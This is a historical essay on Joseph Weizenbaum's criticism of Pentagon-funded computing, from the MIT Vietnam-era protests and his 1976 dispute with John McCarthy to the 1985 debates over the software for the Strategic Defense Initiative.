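# Joseph Weizenbaum's opposition to military computing, from the Vietnam War to Star Wars

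## Pentagon money at MIT and Weizenbaum's turn to protest

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an early critic of his field's work for the military. His family fled Nazi Berlin in 1936, when he was thirteen, and he later earned two degrees in mathematics at what is now Wayne State University in Detroit, according to CHSTM's *Joseph Weizenbaum Personal Archives*, a short guide to his papers. In 1955 he joined the General Electric team that built the first computer system for banking, according to MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*. He came to MIT in 1963 and had tenure within four years. There he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' typed statements into questions. He published it in 1966, and it is now considered the first chatbot.

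From the Vietnam War to the missile-defence plans of the 1980s, Weizenbaum argued that computer scientists should ask what their work was for and refuse to build weapons. His position was awkward because the Pentagon had paid for his best-known program.

### ARPA and Project MAC

The US Defense Department set up its research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. ARPA funded work on time-sharing. Earlier users of large computers mostly handed in a program and waited for the result. A time-shared machine switched among many users so quickly that each could sit at a terminal and get an answer at once. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, described time-sharing in 1961 as a critical step towards artificial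 intelligence, and ARPA's money soon helped advance it. MIT received the money through Project MAC, a computing programme that began in 1963, the year Weizenbaum arrived.

ELIZA depended on time-sharing because a conversational program needs a computer that replies within moments, not the next day. Weizenbaum wrote it within Project MAC, on the project's time-sharing system, and his 1966 paper acknowledges ARPA's sponsorship. ELIZA was therefore Pentagon-funded research, though it was not a weapon and ARPA had not asked for a simulated psychotherapist. MIT was not unusual in taking military money, which dominated American computer science and electrical engineering in these decades, as Finn and DuPont (2020) note in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, their history of a later activist group.

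Some MIT professors sought Pentagon money themselves. By late 1968 the Institute's computer researchers had outgrown an IBM 7094 and moved to a better machine funded by a grant, leaving MIT renting an idle computer. The student newspaper the Harvard Crimson reported that the political scientist Ithiel Pool and his colleagues then began to discuss a vast social science project using the spare machine, with ARPA's behavioural science programme as the sponsor. J. C. R. Licklider, another MIT professor, also pushed the idea. According to the Crimson, it suited ARPA's behavioural scientists, who needed to re-establish themselves within the Pentagon. Student opponents of this "Cambridge Project" charged that its results would help to suppress progressive movements, and that MIT already had a bad name for war research.

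### The protests at MIT, 1967–1973

By then the Vietnam War had made military work a subject of public dispute at MIT. In November 1967 several hundred students sat in at the placement office because Dow Chemical, which supplied napalm to the armed forces, had come to recruit. Faculty members hastily organized a lunchtime meeting on napalm, Vietnam and the university. The meeting filled an auditorium of about 1,200 seats. The Defense Department declined to send a speaker.

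The research stoppage of 4 March 1969 began at a dinner table, where some physics graduate students wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war ended. They cut the idea down to a single day and took a draft statement to their professors, according to Murray Eden's introduction to Allen's *March 4* (1970), a record of the talks given that day and the evening before. The students wanted to protest against the war and what they saw as a misuse of the country's resources. Many of the professors shared the aim but feared that a split over the protest could destabilize MIT, and the planning meetings were often bad-tempered. One student letter urged President Nixon's science adviser to seek closer university ties with the departments for health, housing and transportation instead of the Department of Defense.

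Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost and a long-standing advocate of arms control, doubted that a stoppage would do any good. He wrote to the organizers in December 1968 that continuing study of the arms race would achieve much more than one day without work. Eden himself conceded that even if all basic research stopped, the government might be embarrassed, but the industry that supplied the war would carry on unaffected, at least in the short run. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop a war by withholding research, but less so for a scientist who only wants no part in it. The day did attract attention, and in the newsletter of FAS (1969) the chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of scientists' worries just after the Second World War, saw in it "a rebirth of the kind of concern" that had started his own organization.

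The weapons laboratories were a more concrete target, chiefly MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, where Charles Stark Draper's engineers designed guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles as well as for the Apollo spacecraft. Demonstrators picketed it in November 1969, and police broke up the picket. MIT renamed it the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1970 and made it an independent non-profit corporation in 1973, but it went on designing missile guidance. MIT kept its other big defence laboratory, Lincoln. Stanford University had also spun off its contract-research arm, the Stanford Research Institute, after student protests. Separation was a real gain for people who objected to a university's part in weapons work, but it changed very little for those who objected to the weapons themselves.

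### What Weizenbaum did in these years

There is little record of Weizenbaum's own part. Smithsonian magazine calls him a vocal critic of the Vietnam War, and his daughter Miriam remembers that he felt alienated at MIT and would call it "essentially a branch of the Defense Department." According to the New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*, he came to feel that his work was out of step with his beliefs. These sources are evidence of his opinions, but they don't place him at a particular meeting or on a particular committee. Eden's account of how the March 4 statement came about names physicists, biologists and the linguist Noam Chomsky among the people who drafted it or joined early, but not Weizenbaum. He may still have signed it or stopped work for the day.

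MIT people were also prominent in the campaign against the anti-ballistic missile system (ABM), a plan to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles with other missiles. Wiesner, the physicist Steven Weinberg and the political scientist George Rathjens led the attack on deployment in 1969. They were still defending their testimony to Congress two years later. The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971) reports their 26-page reply to a professional society that had called the testimony misleading.

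Computer people had their own argument to make, since no ABM system could work without computers. The July issue of the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1969) carried an item by Daniel McCracken on the computer side of the ABM, along with readers' comments on the "social responsibilities of computer people." Stanford's library holds newsletters and clippings from a group under the title *Computer Professionals Against ABMs* (1971), one of them headed with the group's verdict that the project was "a dangerous mistake." The catalogue entry does not mention Weizenbaum, and the group's fit with his views does not prove that he joined. His papers at MIT, mostly letters, teaching materials and research files from the 1950s to the 1990s, are the most likely place to find out.

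### His own explanation

In April 1985, Weizenbaum told The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, that computers preserve existing institutions. He thought that banks, facing a flood of cheques in the 1950s, might have had to decentralize without the machine he helped design. When ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, asked whether he had had such concerns at the time, he answered, "Not in the slightest." He had enormously enjoyed the job's hard technical problems, such as making a machine handle crumpled cheques of different sizes. He was absorbed in being a professional, and it never occurred to him that the work might have social effects he would regret.

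Weizenbaum dated his turn to protest to roughly his first ten years at MIT, during the Vietnam War and the civil rights movement, in which he took part. The conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him. He said that, having been born in Germany, he "couldn't relax and sit by" while his own university behaved in the same way. Once he was engaged in politics, he began to write about it, sometimes only for himself or in letters. He found that writing, like programming, exposed gaps in what he had thought he understood.

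This explains Weizenbaum's motive convincingly, but the comparison between American and German universities needs some care. People at MIT did speak up in the late 1960s. The university's president, Howard Johnson, opened the 1967 meeting on napalm, although he would not speak publicly about the war itself, and the organizers of March 4 told the administration about their plans because they trusted it. A professor at MIT could object at far less risk than a professor in Germany in 1935. But that difference also helps Weizenbaum's case, since people who can object safely have less excuse for keeping quiet. The parallel holds mainly for the habit he had noticed in himself at General Electric, of being so absorbed in a technical problem that he never asked what it was for.

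### Was computing military from birth?

In the same interview Weizenbaum said that the computer was "born to the military." He said the first American machine was made to calculate the paths of shells, the British one to break codes, and Konrad Zuse's in Germany to do the mathematics of military aircraft design.

The first two examples are sound. The US Army paid for ENIAC, finished in 1945, to produce firing tables for artillery, and British codebreakers used Colossus against German ciphers. Zuse is a weaker example. He had worked for an aircraft manufacturer, but he started building in his parents' flat in the 1930s, with private money, because he was tired of doing engineering calculations by hand. Official aeronautical funding came later. Weizenbaum also left out early civilian examples. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built an electronic calculator at Iowa State College around 1940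 to solve systems of linear equations. Longo (2013), writing about the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley in *On the Procrustean Bed*, records that the insurance company Prudential was studying electronic computers just after the war. The first UNIVAC went to the US Census Bureau in 1951, and Weizenbaum's own cheque-handling system was civilian too. Governments paid for several of the decisive early machines for use in war, but businesses and government offices wanted computers for civilian purposes almost from the start.

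His second claim was that the military had paid "directly or indirectly" for the vast majority of computer research and development since 1945. This matters more to his argument than who built what in the 1940s, because funding influences what people work on next. The claim is close to true for university laboratories like his, but harder to defend for the industry, at least by 1985. Finn and DuPont report that about half of Silicon Valley's chips once went to the military, but that venture capital began to diversify the region's economy in the 1970s. "Indirectly" can cover any commercial product with a defence contract somewhere in its history. Read that broadly, the claim is hard to refute, but it does not help a researcher much in predicting where a particular project will end up.

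### From the 1965 symposium to the 1972 essay

Weizenbaum's public warnings started earlier than his recollection in 1985 suggests. At a 1965 symposium of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, he recalled that atomic scientists had felt after 1945 that they had "known sin." He said that computer people would soon be publishing their own version of the clock that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how near it thinks the world is to disaster. He thought that computers were potentially dangerous and that few of his colleagues would admit it. He said they had to learn to tell right from wrong in their work, and to say "I will not do this."

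That was in 1965, two years after he came to MIT and a year before he published ELIZA. MIT News traces his criticism of AI to his shock at how seriously people took the program, but his worry about the profession's responsibility must have begun earlier. He already had a general idea of refusal then, and the war later gave him something specific to refuse.

By 1972 Weizenbaum was naming military systems in his writing. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an essay in the journal Science, distinguishes programs that rest on a theory from those that don't. If a mathematician disagrees with a result from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, the disagreement is about mathematics, unless there is a programming error, and people can argue about it. Many of the large programs that governments and armies rely on have no such theory. Teams of programmers patch them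 together over years until they work, and then most of the programmers leave. Weizenbaum's examples of these programs were the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the Pentagon's war games.

Because nobody understood these systems, Weizenbaum argued, decisions now depended on rules that no one knew explicitly, and no one dared to change the rules because a substantial change would probably break the system. He borrowed this worry from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that human criticism of a machine might come too late to matter. Weizenbaum added an argument about blame. A bomber pilot already works at a great "psychological distance" from the people he burns, because he never sees them. Computer systems similarly distance policy makers from their decisions, because they believe they are deciding when they have handed the decision to a program. When Weizenbaum's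 father settled arguments with "it is written," his son could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree, but the Pentagon's systems, Weizenbaum wrote, in a real sense had no authors.

Weizenbaum's reasoning about complexity is good, and he supported it with an example any programmer would recognize, the widely disliked operating systems that nobody could replace. His argument about the war is much weaker. He cited no source for the Vietnam targeting systems and did not describe how any of them worked, so a reader cannot tell whether officers followed their output or overruled it. His warning about nuclear weapons rests on an accident in September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once. A similar error in a military command system, he wrote, could launch nuclear missiles. The accident proves that a bug can do sudden and irreversible physical damage,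 but whether one could launch a missile depends on the checks between the program and the launch, which he did not discuss. He added that only censorship hid the number of such accidents with conventional weapons, a claim readers could not check either.

Weizenbaum also demanded less in the essay than his 1965 remarks might suggest. He asked computer scientists to be modest in their claims, to make the limits of their systems clear and to restrict the work they were willing to do. He called "if I don't do it, someone else will" a thoroughly immoral position, and he insisted that the individual "can and must decide." But he named no kind of research that everyone ought to refuse. He said that every scientist had to face the question "what shall I be?" and that he could answer it only for himself.

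## The Vietnam War in Computer Power and Human Reason

In his 1972 essay, Weizenbaum left each scientist to decide alone what to refuse. He was more definite in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he opposed computing projects "that represent an attack on life itself" or that put a machine where people need "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love." He also opposed projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects," unless they met a pressing human need that people could not easily meet another way.

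Weizenbaum drew much of his evidence from the Vietnam War and used it to attack what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason." Instrumental reason, an idea he took from the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, means reasoning only about how to reach a goal, without asking whether the goal is right. A general who compares two ways of destroying a bridge is reasoning instrumentally. Weizenbaum accepted such reasoning in itself but objected when people would listen to no other kind, so that nobody could seriously ask whether to destroy the bridge at all. He made a related distinction between deciding, a calculation that someone could program, and choosing, which takes human judgment.

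### The electronic barrier

One of Weizenbaum's examples was a group of scientists who wanted to stop the American bombing in Vietnam. According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture slides on the book, they did not think it was enough to oppose the bombing on moral grounds. They suggested the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

The proposal came out of a 1966 summer study that a group of Boston-area professors conducted with Jason, a panel of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon. Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People*, an antiwar study of the panel, explains that after the Second World War the Defense Department wanted to keep the advice of scientists who were returning to their universities. According to Science for the People, a radical scientists' organization, Jason had some forty members, including some of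 the best-known physicists in America. MIT's Jerome Wiesner was one of the professors who had suggested the summer study to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense.

The scientists reported that bombing North Vietnam had not measurably affected its ability to support the war in the South. They proposed a barrier across the routes that carried men and supplies. Aircraft would scatter small mines and sensors that could detect footsteps and trucks, and other aircraft would drop cluster bombs on whatever the sensors detected. The plan called for about 20 million of the small mines a month and would cost about $800 million a year.

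Weizenbaum described this episode fairly. The scientists objected to the bombing mainly because it did not work, and they proposed another weapon, the sensor barrier, to replace it. The United States continued bombing the North for two more years. From late 1967 until 1973, the Air Force ran the sensor system over the supply routes in Laos, with computers in Thailand analysing the signals, and used it to direct air strikes.

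There is still a reasonable defence of the scientists' decision to design the barrier. McNamara had already heard moral objections to the war, and he could do more with a plan. A less destructive plan might have saved lives even if it involved mines. Weizenbaum could not answer this just by saying that the barrier failed, because he would then be judging the scientists by results, as they had judged the bombing. If the barrier had ended the bombing and halved the deaths, he would have had to say either that they were still wrong to design it or that they had made a sensible bet.

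Weizenbaum's better argument is that the scientists could have told McNamara that the bombing was wrong as well as useless. By arguing only that it was ineffective, they left McNamara free to conclude that a more effective campaign would have been acceptable.

### Cambodia and the Pentagon's computers

Weizenbaum's Cambodia example concerned records rather than weapons. Hersh (1983) recounts in *Cambodia* that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a highly classified briefing on bombing options in the administration's first weeks. The job went to Colonel Ray Sitton, known in the Pentagon as "Mr. B-52." B-52 bombers flew thousands of secret raids on Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, while the United States officially recognized the country as neutral. A Senate committee began to investigate in July 1973. According to RallyPoint's *Senate Begins Investigations Into Secret Bombing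 of Cambodia*, the Pentagon acknowledged that Nixon and his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, had authorized the raids. The bombing records also turned out to have been falsified, though Laird and Kissinger denied knowing about it.

In a chapter on programs that nobody understands, Weizenbaum wrote that someone had "fixed" the Pentagon's computers to turn true strike reports from the field into false ones. He thought the government leaders who felt privileged to see these secret reports believed them because they came from a computer. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had complained about having to become "slaves" to computers. Weizenbaum used the same word for the leaders, who he said did not notice they had become slaves until their own lies caught them.

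The records were falsified, but Weizenbaum seems to have been wrong about where this happened. Hal Knight, a former Air Force major who had worked at a radar site in South Vietnam, told the senators that he had burned the papers showing the true targets and reported strikes inside South Vietnam instead. The true reports travelled through a separate secret channel. The data was therefore already false when it reached the Pentagon's computers, and nobody needed a special program to falsify it. The men who had ordered the raids knew that the bombs were falling on Cambodia, but the false records misled Congress and officials who had not been told, including the Secretary of the Air Force, Robert Seamans.

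Cambodia is therefore a poor example of a system too complex for anyone to be responsible for it. Clerks keeping paper files could have told the same lie, and the senators could trace it to officers and their orders. If Moorer's complaint was meant to explain the false records, he was blaming machines for something people did deliberately. The episode does support Weizenbaum's more modest point that readers of a computer report cannot tell from it who entered the data or why, and that people who trust the machine have little reason to ask.

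Later research partly supports another passage in the same chapter. Weizenbaum wrote that officers with no idea of how their computers worked had in effect let them choose which hamlets to bomb and which areas to make free-fire zones, where pilots could attack anyone. As in 1972, he offered little evidence. But the American command did have a computerized Hamlet Evaluation System, which turned advisers' answers to a long questionnaire into a security grade for each hamlet. In 2018 the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose scores lay just above and just below the cutoffs for rounding to a different grade. Those just below were more likely to be bombed, although the two groups were otherwise much alike. The rounding rule therefore affected where bombs fell, though few commanders or local officials can have known about it. They still made decisions of their own, so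 it is too strong to say that the computers chose the targets.

### Speech recognition

Weizenbaum also applied his rule to speech recognition, which his colleagues were still researching. ARPA had begun a five-year programme in 1971 to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976.

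Weizenbaum asked who would use a speech-recognition machine. He thought it might cost too much even for a large hospital, according to the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, another lecture slide on the book. The remaining potential users were governments and a few very large companies. The Navy hoped to control its ships by voice, and governments could use listening machines to monitor telephone calls, a task that then took a great deal of labour. He wrote that ARPA saw the project as "a long step toward a fully automated battlefield," and he saw no reason to advise his students to work towards that.

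General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, had already described an automated battlefield in 1969. He predicted that sensors, computers and automatic fire control would let the Army find and hit enemy forces almost instantly, and the system in Laos was a crude working version. But speech recognition was a small part of that plan, and an odd one for Weizenbaum to single out, since a person still has to give a voice command.

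Weizenbaum was badly wrong about how much speech recognition would cost, since it now runs on ordinary phones. He also said that it would not make any pressing human problem easier to solve, but it has helped people who cannot type and, through automatic captions, people who cannot hear. He was right about surveillance. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been turning telephone calls into searchable text since the mid-2000s.

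In a review of the book that he sent to the New York Times (Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*), the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg granted that speech machines might make large-scale wiretapping "irresistible." He added that they might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. He wanted society to prepare for both possibilities, and he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence that anyone could tell in advance which inventions were dangerous.

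### McCarthy's attack and Weizenbaum's answer

The angriest reply came from John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence." In a 1976 review called "An Unreasonable Book," he denied that the Defense Department supported speech recognition to listen to telephone calls. He called the idea "biased, baseless, false" and apparently malicious. He wrote that the scientists who proposed the programme had given quite different reasons, and that the officials who approved it were not ogres. He also rejected the demand that research should answer a known need, arguing that no committee studying existing problems of communication had invented the telephone.

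In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had never made the charge about telephone calls. He had said that the sponsor wanted an automated battlefield, and had added his own opinion that governments and other large organizations would use speech recognition for snooping once they had it. Weizenbaum wins this exchange, because in his remark about snooping he was predicting how people would use the technology, not saying why the sponsor had paid for it.

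Weizenbaum was less careful with his evidence. He cited a New York Times report of August 1975 that the NSA intercepted nearly all "non-telephone" messages leaving the country and sorted them by computer. He wrote that telephone calls were "clearly" exempt only because of technical limitations. The report, as he quoted it, does not establish that, since the law and the political risk of tapping Americans' telephones could also have deterred the agency.

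McCarthy and Weizenbaum mostly stated their loyalties on military funding itself. McCarthy thought scientists had a duty to defend the Defense Department against unjust attacks. Weizenbaum answered that the department was "on the whole bad" and that most people in the world would agree with him in putting "Defense" in quotation marks. McCarthy had an interest in the matter, since *Recent Research in Computer Science* (McCarthy, Binford and colleagues, 1977) lists ARPA as the sponsor of his laboratory's research. But ARPA had also paid for Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Researchers cannot tell which projects will end in a weapon just by having a low opinion of the Pentagon, a problem Weizenbaum took up again in 1986.

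McCarthy also attributed the book to "new left" politics and to a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT. Weizenbaum compared the political label to "pinko" and "commie" and called the tenure claim absurd. Neither accusation, even if true, would have made his arguments wrong.

Weizenbaum's attacks on colleagues did him harm. Benjamin Kuipers, then a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory, agreed in a published reaction that the book raised important concerns, but thought that its harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against AI researchers obscured them. Kuipers had himself been a conscientious objector during the war, and he later refused military funding after finding that the Pentagon's interest in his research on mental maps related to cruise missiles.

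### Who decides what research to refuse

McCarthy's more serious worry was about power. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found this "menacing" because he thought applying it to any particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, that people need no experts to guide them on moral questions.

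This is a believable account of what he meant, but it leaves him open to an objection from Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) observed that nobody can know what another person's conscience tells him, so "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted." The barrier is an awkward case for Weizenbaum because some of its designers had consulted their consciences and concluded that they should stop the bombing, yet their plan called for 20 million mines a month.

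Buchanan also thought that Weizenbaum's guidelines excluded too much, because almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have side effects that nobody could foresee. Weizenbaum's exception for pressing human needs partly answers this objection, since few people would doubt the need for energy. But the exception requires someone to judge correctly what people will need, and Weizenbaum misjudged this in his own example, speech recognition.

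The two men differed most sharply over whether a refusal needs reasons. Discussing experiments that combine the genes of different organisms, Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain an obligation to protect life from being treated as an object. Buchanan called this anti-rationalism and asked how the public and its representatives could make informed decisions about research if scientists would not give reasons for stopping it. Buchanan is right when a scientist wants other people to stop as well, but one who only wants to leave a project owes the public much less of an explanation. Weizenbaum did give reasons against speech recognition, so it is possible to judge which were good.

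### Distance and responsibility

Weizenbaum's answer to McCarthy also refines his old argument about psychological distance. He wrote that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some distance from the patient, and that many other jobs require something similar. The danger comes when the habit spreads, until the surgeon sees every patient, and finally himself, as an object. By this standard, an officer may study a target list coldly as long as he remembers that people live there. This is fairer to soldiers and engineers than objecting to all psychological distance, though it is hard for others to tell whether someone still remembers.

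Buchanan offered a practical remedy for the loss of responsibility. He argued that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and is willing to overrule it. Programmers, he suggested, can help by building systems that show their reasoning and let users question the assumptions behind it. Lederberg thought some programs would grow too complex for this, and that people should treat them as experiments and trust them only as far as experience justified.

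Both proposals are useful against the kind of error Weizenbaum feared in the hamlet grades. An officer who could see that one hamlet had missed a better grade by a rounding error might have spared it. The proposals would have done little about Cambodia, where the data were false before any program ran. They would have done nothing about the barrier, because its designers understood very well how it was supposed to work.

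## The 1985 Star Wars debate and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

In March 1983, seven years after McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The two men also disagreed about the Pentagon's response, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. It was soon nicknamed "Star Wars" because parts of the shield would be in space. Its weapons would attack in layers, hitting the missiles as they rose, then the warheads as they crossed space, and finally the remaining warheads as they came down.

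People could not run such a battle by hand. Computers would have to detect the launch, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check whether each shot had worked. Estimates of the program's length ranged from 10 million instructions to 100 million lines. Anthony Ralston quoted the 100 million figure in *Star Wars*, an essay on the responsibility of his fellow computer scientists.

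According to The Tech, SDI research made up a quarter of the $300 million annual budget of Lincoln Laboratory, the defence laboratory MIT had kept after the Vietnam protests. In early 1985 Weizenbaum joined about 40 professors who asked for a committee to look into changes in MIT's academic atmosphere. That April he told ben-Aaron that he expected SDI to embed the computer firmly in the world's military systems.

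### Why nobody could test the shield

The best-known technical critic was David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent years on programs for military aircraft. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reports that he was one of nine scientists on a panel that advised the SDI office on computing. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent the office eight short essays with his letter.

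Parnas (1985) began the essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If continuous mathematics describes a machine, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested the machine at several points can trust it in between. Software lacks this property, so a program may handle one case perfectly and fail on another that is almost identical. A large program also has far too many cases to test them all.

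Programmers find and fix errors by using a system and watching it fail. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's programmers would have no such chance, because the software's first real use would be in a nuclear war that might be over in an hour or so. It would face missiles and decoys they had never seen, and the enemy would be attacking its computers and communication links at the same time.

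Supporters hoped that several layers would make up for the faults of each one. Suppose that 9,000 warheads, about the size of the Soviet strategic arsenal in 1985, meet three layers that each stop 90 per cent of what reaches them. The first layer lets 900 through, the second 90 and the third nine. But this calculation works only if the layers fail independently, so that getting past one layer does not make a warhead more likely to get past the next.

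If all three layers use the same program to recognize decoys, and it classifies every real warhead as a decoy, all 9,000 get through. Even a 1 per cent chance of such a fault raises the average number of warheads that get through from nine to about 99. That average is misleading, because the actual result would be either about nine or all 9,000.

Parnas raised the problem of independence at a debate at Stanford in December 1985. This account of the debate comes from Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) and was written by Dave Caulkins, who belonged to a group opposed to SDI and warned readers that he might be biased. Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist and former student of Parnas, proposed a fleet of separate platforms, each with its own sensors, weapons and computers. Different companies could write the software, and Lipton said even the KGB could write some of it. Engineers could test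 each platform by itself. Parnas answered that the task was so hard that the platforms would have to share all their information, which would make them a single system.

Lipton's idea would have removed the single shared program, but a clever new decoy could still have fooled every company's software. Martin Moore, a software analyst, gave a numerical example of this kind of failure in Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an online digest. He imagined 100 platforms and a fault that has already disabled one of them. If the fault has a 70 per cent chance of disabling each of the others, there is only about an even chance that at least 30 still work.

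Moore did not oppose such systems, however. He had written most of the central software that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, and he pointed out that nobody could fully test that either. He still considered the risk of failure acceptably low. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every untested system is worthless, but the comparison with missile defense is limited because a stray rocket does not try to deceive the people tracking it, as an attacker would.

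### The debate at MIT

In autumn 1985 four computer scientists debated "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" at MIT. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an association critical of the computer's growing role in war, sponsored the debate. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the New York Times covered it and that his own report appeared in CPSR's newsletter that autumn.

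The exact date is uncertain. CPSR's Boston chapter also co-sponsored an SDI forum at MIT on 21 October, which may have been a separate event, since The Tech named different speakers. The main speaker was James Ionson, the SDI office's director of science and technology. He predicted an 85 percent chance that the shield, which nobody had yet designed, could stop all but one Soviet missile.

Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, moderated the debate and outlined the plan. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the debate, reports that some of the audience laughed when he mentioned that the system would keep a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. It would be hard for computers scattered across space to keep their records identical and up to date while exchanging messages during an attack.

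Parnas argued that nobody could know that the software would work when the country needed it. His standard was the confidence a driver has that the car will start, not perfection. He also thought that SDI would weaken the United States. He explained at Stanford that Americans could never trust the shield enough to give up their missiles, while the Soviets would have to plan as if it worked.

Weizenbaum, who had never served on the SDI panel, spoke on the same side. His main technical point was what Bowyer, in *Video Review*, calls the "impossibility argument": nobody can write software for a system whose specifications cannot be known in advance. A specification sets out how a program must handle whatever inputs it receives. Weizenbaum's old team at General Electric could collect crumpled cheques to find out what their machine had to handle, but SDI's designers had no way to collect examples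 of a Soviet attack. The Soviets would plan the attack after studying the shield, and could change the plan on the day.

Taken literally, the argument is too strong. People write programs for situations they cannot predict. A chess program, for example, plays against an opponent whose moves its author does not know. Chess has fixed rules, so the author can at least specify every legal move, but Soviet engineers had no such rules to follow. Without a specification, programmers could write a program but could not know whether it was the right one. Bowyer reduces Parnas's case to almost the same premise and draws this more careful conclusion, and in that form the argument is very hard to answer.

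Charles Seitz, who had invented a parallel computer called the Cosmic Cube, tried to answer it with a better design. He proposed a hierarchy in which the bottom units would process raw sensor data and pass simpler information upwards. He argued that engineers understand hierarchies well and can build and test them in separate modules, and he quoted the SDI panel's view that the choice of design mattered much more than programming technique.

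This reply was more serious than it may sound, because the panel had already made a concession. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August, reported in Neumann's forum that they accepted Parnas's verdict on the original design and hoped to change the problem until it became solvable. Yet testing each module does not test the whole shield against a real attack. Bowyer found that most students who analysed the debate thought Seitz had not refuted Parnas. Parnas also told a Senate subcommittee that his criticisms applied to decentralized designs, according to the press report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

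Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, used part of his time to rebut Parnas's essays and suggested that the software's size might be made an asset. He also cited the space shuttle as proof that large, complex programs can work. Parnas replied that NASA can put off a launch until the last second, but a president cannot telephone Moscow to postpone a nuclear war. Bowyer's comparison of SDI with five other systems, including a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet, supports Parnas. Only SDI faced every difficulty on Bowyer's list, including strict deadlines, computers that had to work together over long distances, and an enemy trying to fool the software.

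### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy did not take part in the MIT debate, but he had been answering the critics since the summer. In his draft notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. He argued that engineers could test the software in simulated battles harder than any real one, prove mathematically that parts of it were correct, and have a computer check the proofs. He made a similar point at a press conference that August, where reporters asked one question about it.

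McCarthy was right that no such law exists, and his point usefully corrected Ralston, who had declared that software problems "doom" the project and that nobody would write so many correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. In his *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy accused colleagues of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to help the campaign against SDI.

But a mathematical proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. If the specification describes the wrong attack, the program will still fail, however good the methods of proof. McCarthy partly recognized this, writing that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. He also argued that nobody could say how hard the software would be to write because its requirements were still completely unknown. That was a good reason to distrust the critics' estimates of the software's length,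 but in making the argument McCarthy also conceded much of Weizenbaum's case.

McCarthy's favourite example was AT&T's telephone switching software, which he said had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested the whole of it. In July he put it at about 10 million instructions, and in August at close to 50 million lines. Barry Shein of Boston University was unconvinced. A friend at Bell had told him that when callers in Manhattan were cut off, they simply redialled, not knowing that 25,000 other calls had been lost too. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto thought that the telephone system might well be more complicated than SDI would ever be. Both may have been right, but SDI would also have to work against an enemy trying to defeat it, a problem the telephone system did not face from its callers.

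McCarthy argued from what was possible in theory, and Parnas from more than twenty years of watching software fail. *Speaking as scientists*, a comparison of physicists and computer professionals in the Star Wars debate, finds this split between theory and practice throughout the computing profession. Physicists agreed more because they could appeal to laws of nature.

### If the shield had worked

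Parnas and Weizenbaum agreed about the software but not about military work. Parnas wrote that he had never objected to defence research, had done a good deal of it himself, and objected only to features peculiar to SDI. A design he could trust would have removed his main reason for resigning, but it would not have satisfied Weizenbaum. According to McCarthy's account in Neumann's forum, Weizenbaum held that SDI sought a technological solution to a problem that people should solve morally.

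Like the scientists who proposed the sensor barrier in Vietnam, Weizenbaum argued at MIT that a military plan would not work. But this was not his only argument, so the charge he had made against those scientists does not apply to him.

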